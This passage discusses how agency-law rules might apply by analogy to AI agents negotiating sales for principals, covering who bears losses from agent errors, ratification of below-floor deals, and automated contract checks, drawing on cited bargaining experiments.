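A secret floor may therefore not protect a seller whose agent agrees to a lower price. These rules concern human agents, and the definition of agency Rasmusen quotes requires a person to consent to act for another. Software can't consent, so applying the rules to AI agents is an argument by analogy.

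Rasmusen argues that the loss from an agent's mistake should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it more easily. If an AI agent sells the van for $930 because of a misplaced decimal point, the buyer could easily have noticed the error. If it sells for $9,300 against a secret floor of $9,700, only the seller could have prevented the mistake. He adds that a rule that always puts the loss on the same side gives the other side no reason to be careful.

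Rules on when an agent's signature binds its principal can also affect the number of impasses. If principals could cancel any contract that broke a private instruction, a careful buyer would insist on confirmation from the seller before relying on a deal. But nervous principals would give their agents narrower mandates if every signature were binding. One compromise is to let the seller's agent sell at $9,700 or more on its own authority, and accept $9,300 subject to the seller's ratification within an hour. The buyer then risks the seller spending that hour looking for a better offer.

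### Checking a contract before it binds

A seller who worries that its agent will sign a losing contract can block such contracts with a check like the one in Erdogan and colleagues' bargaining experiment, without inflating the price floor. The check should use the seller's true limit of $9,000. A check set at $9,700 would also block deals the seller would welcome at prices between the two.

Blocking bad contracts can waste surplus if the agents get no further chance to agree. In Liang and Xu's main test, 138 contracts left one side with a loss. If a check had blocked them all and the talks had ended there, the agreement rate would have fallen from 98.9% to 92.5%. Those contracts wasted only 0.6% of the possible surplus, because most of what one side lost went to the other. Ending those talks without a deal would have wasted roughly 6%.

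A check can also fail if its figures are wrong or out of date. If the seller overestimates the van's trade-in value by $400, the program will reject every offer below $9,400, including some that would have left the seller better off. If another dealer makes a better offer during the talks and nobody updates the limit, the program will approve a sale at $9,100 that the seller should now refuse.
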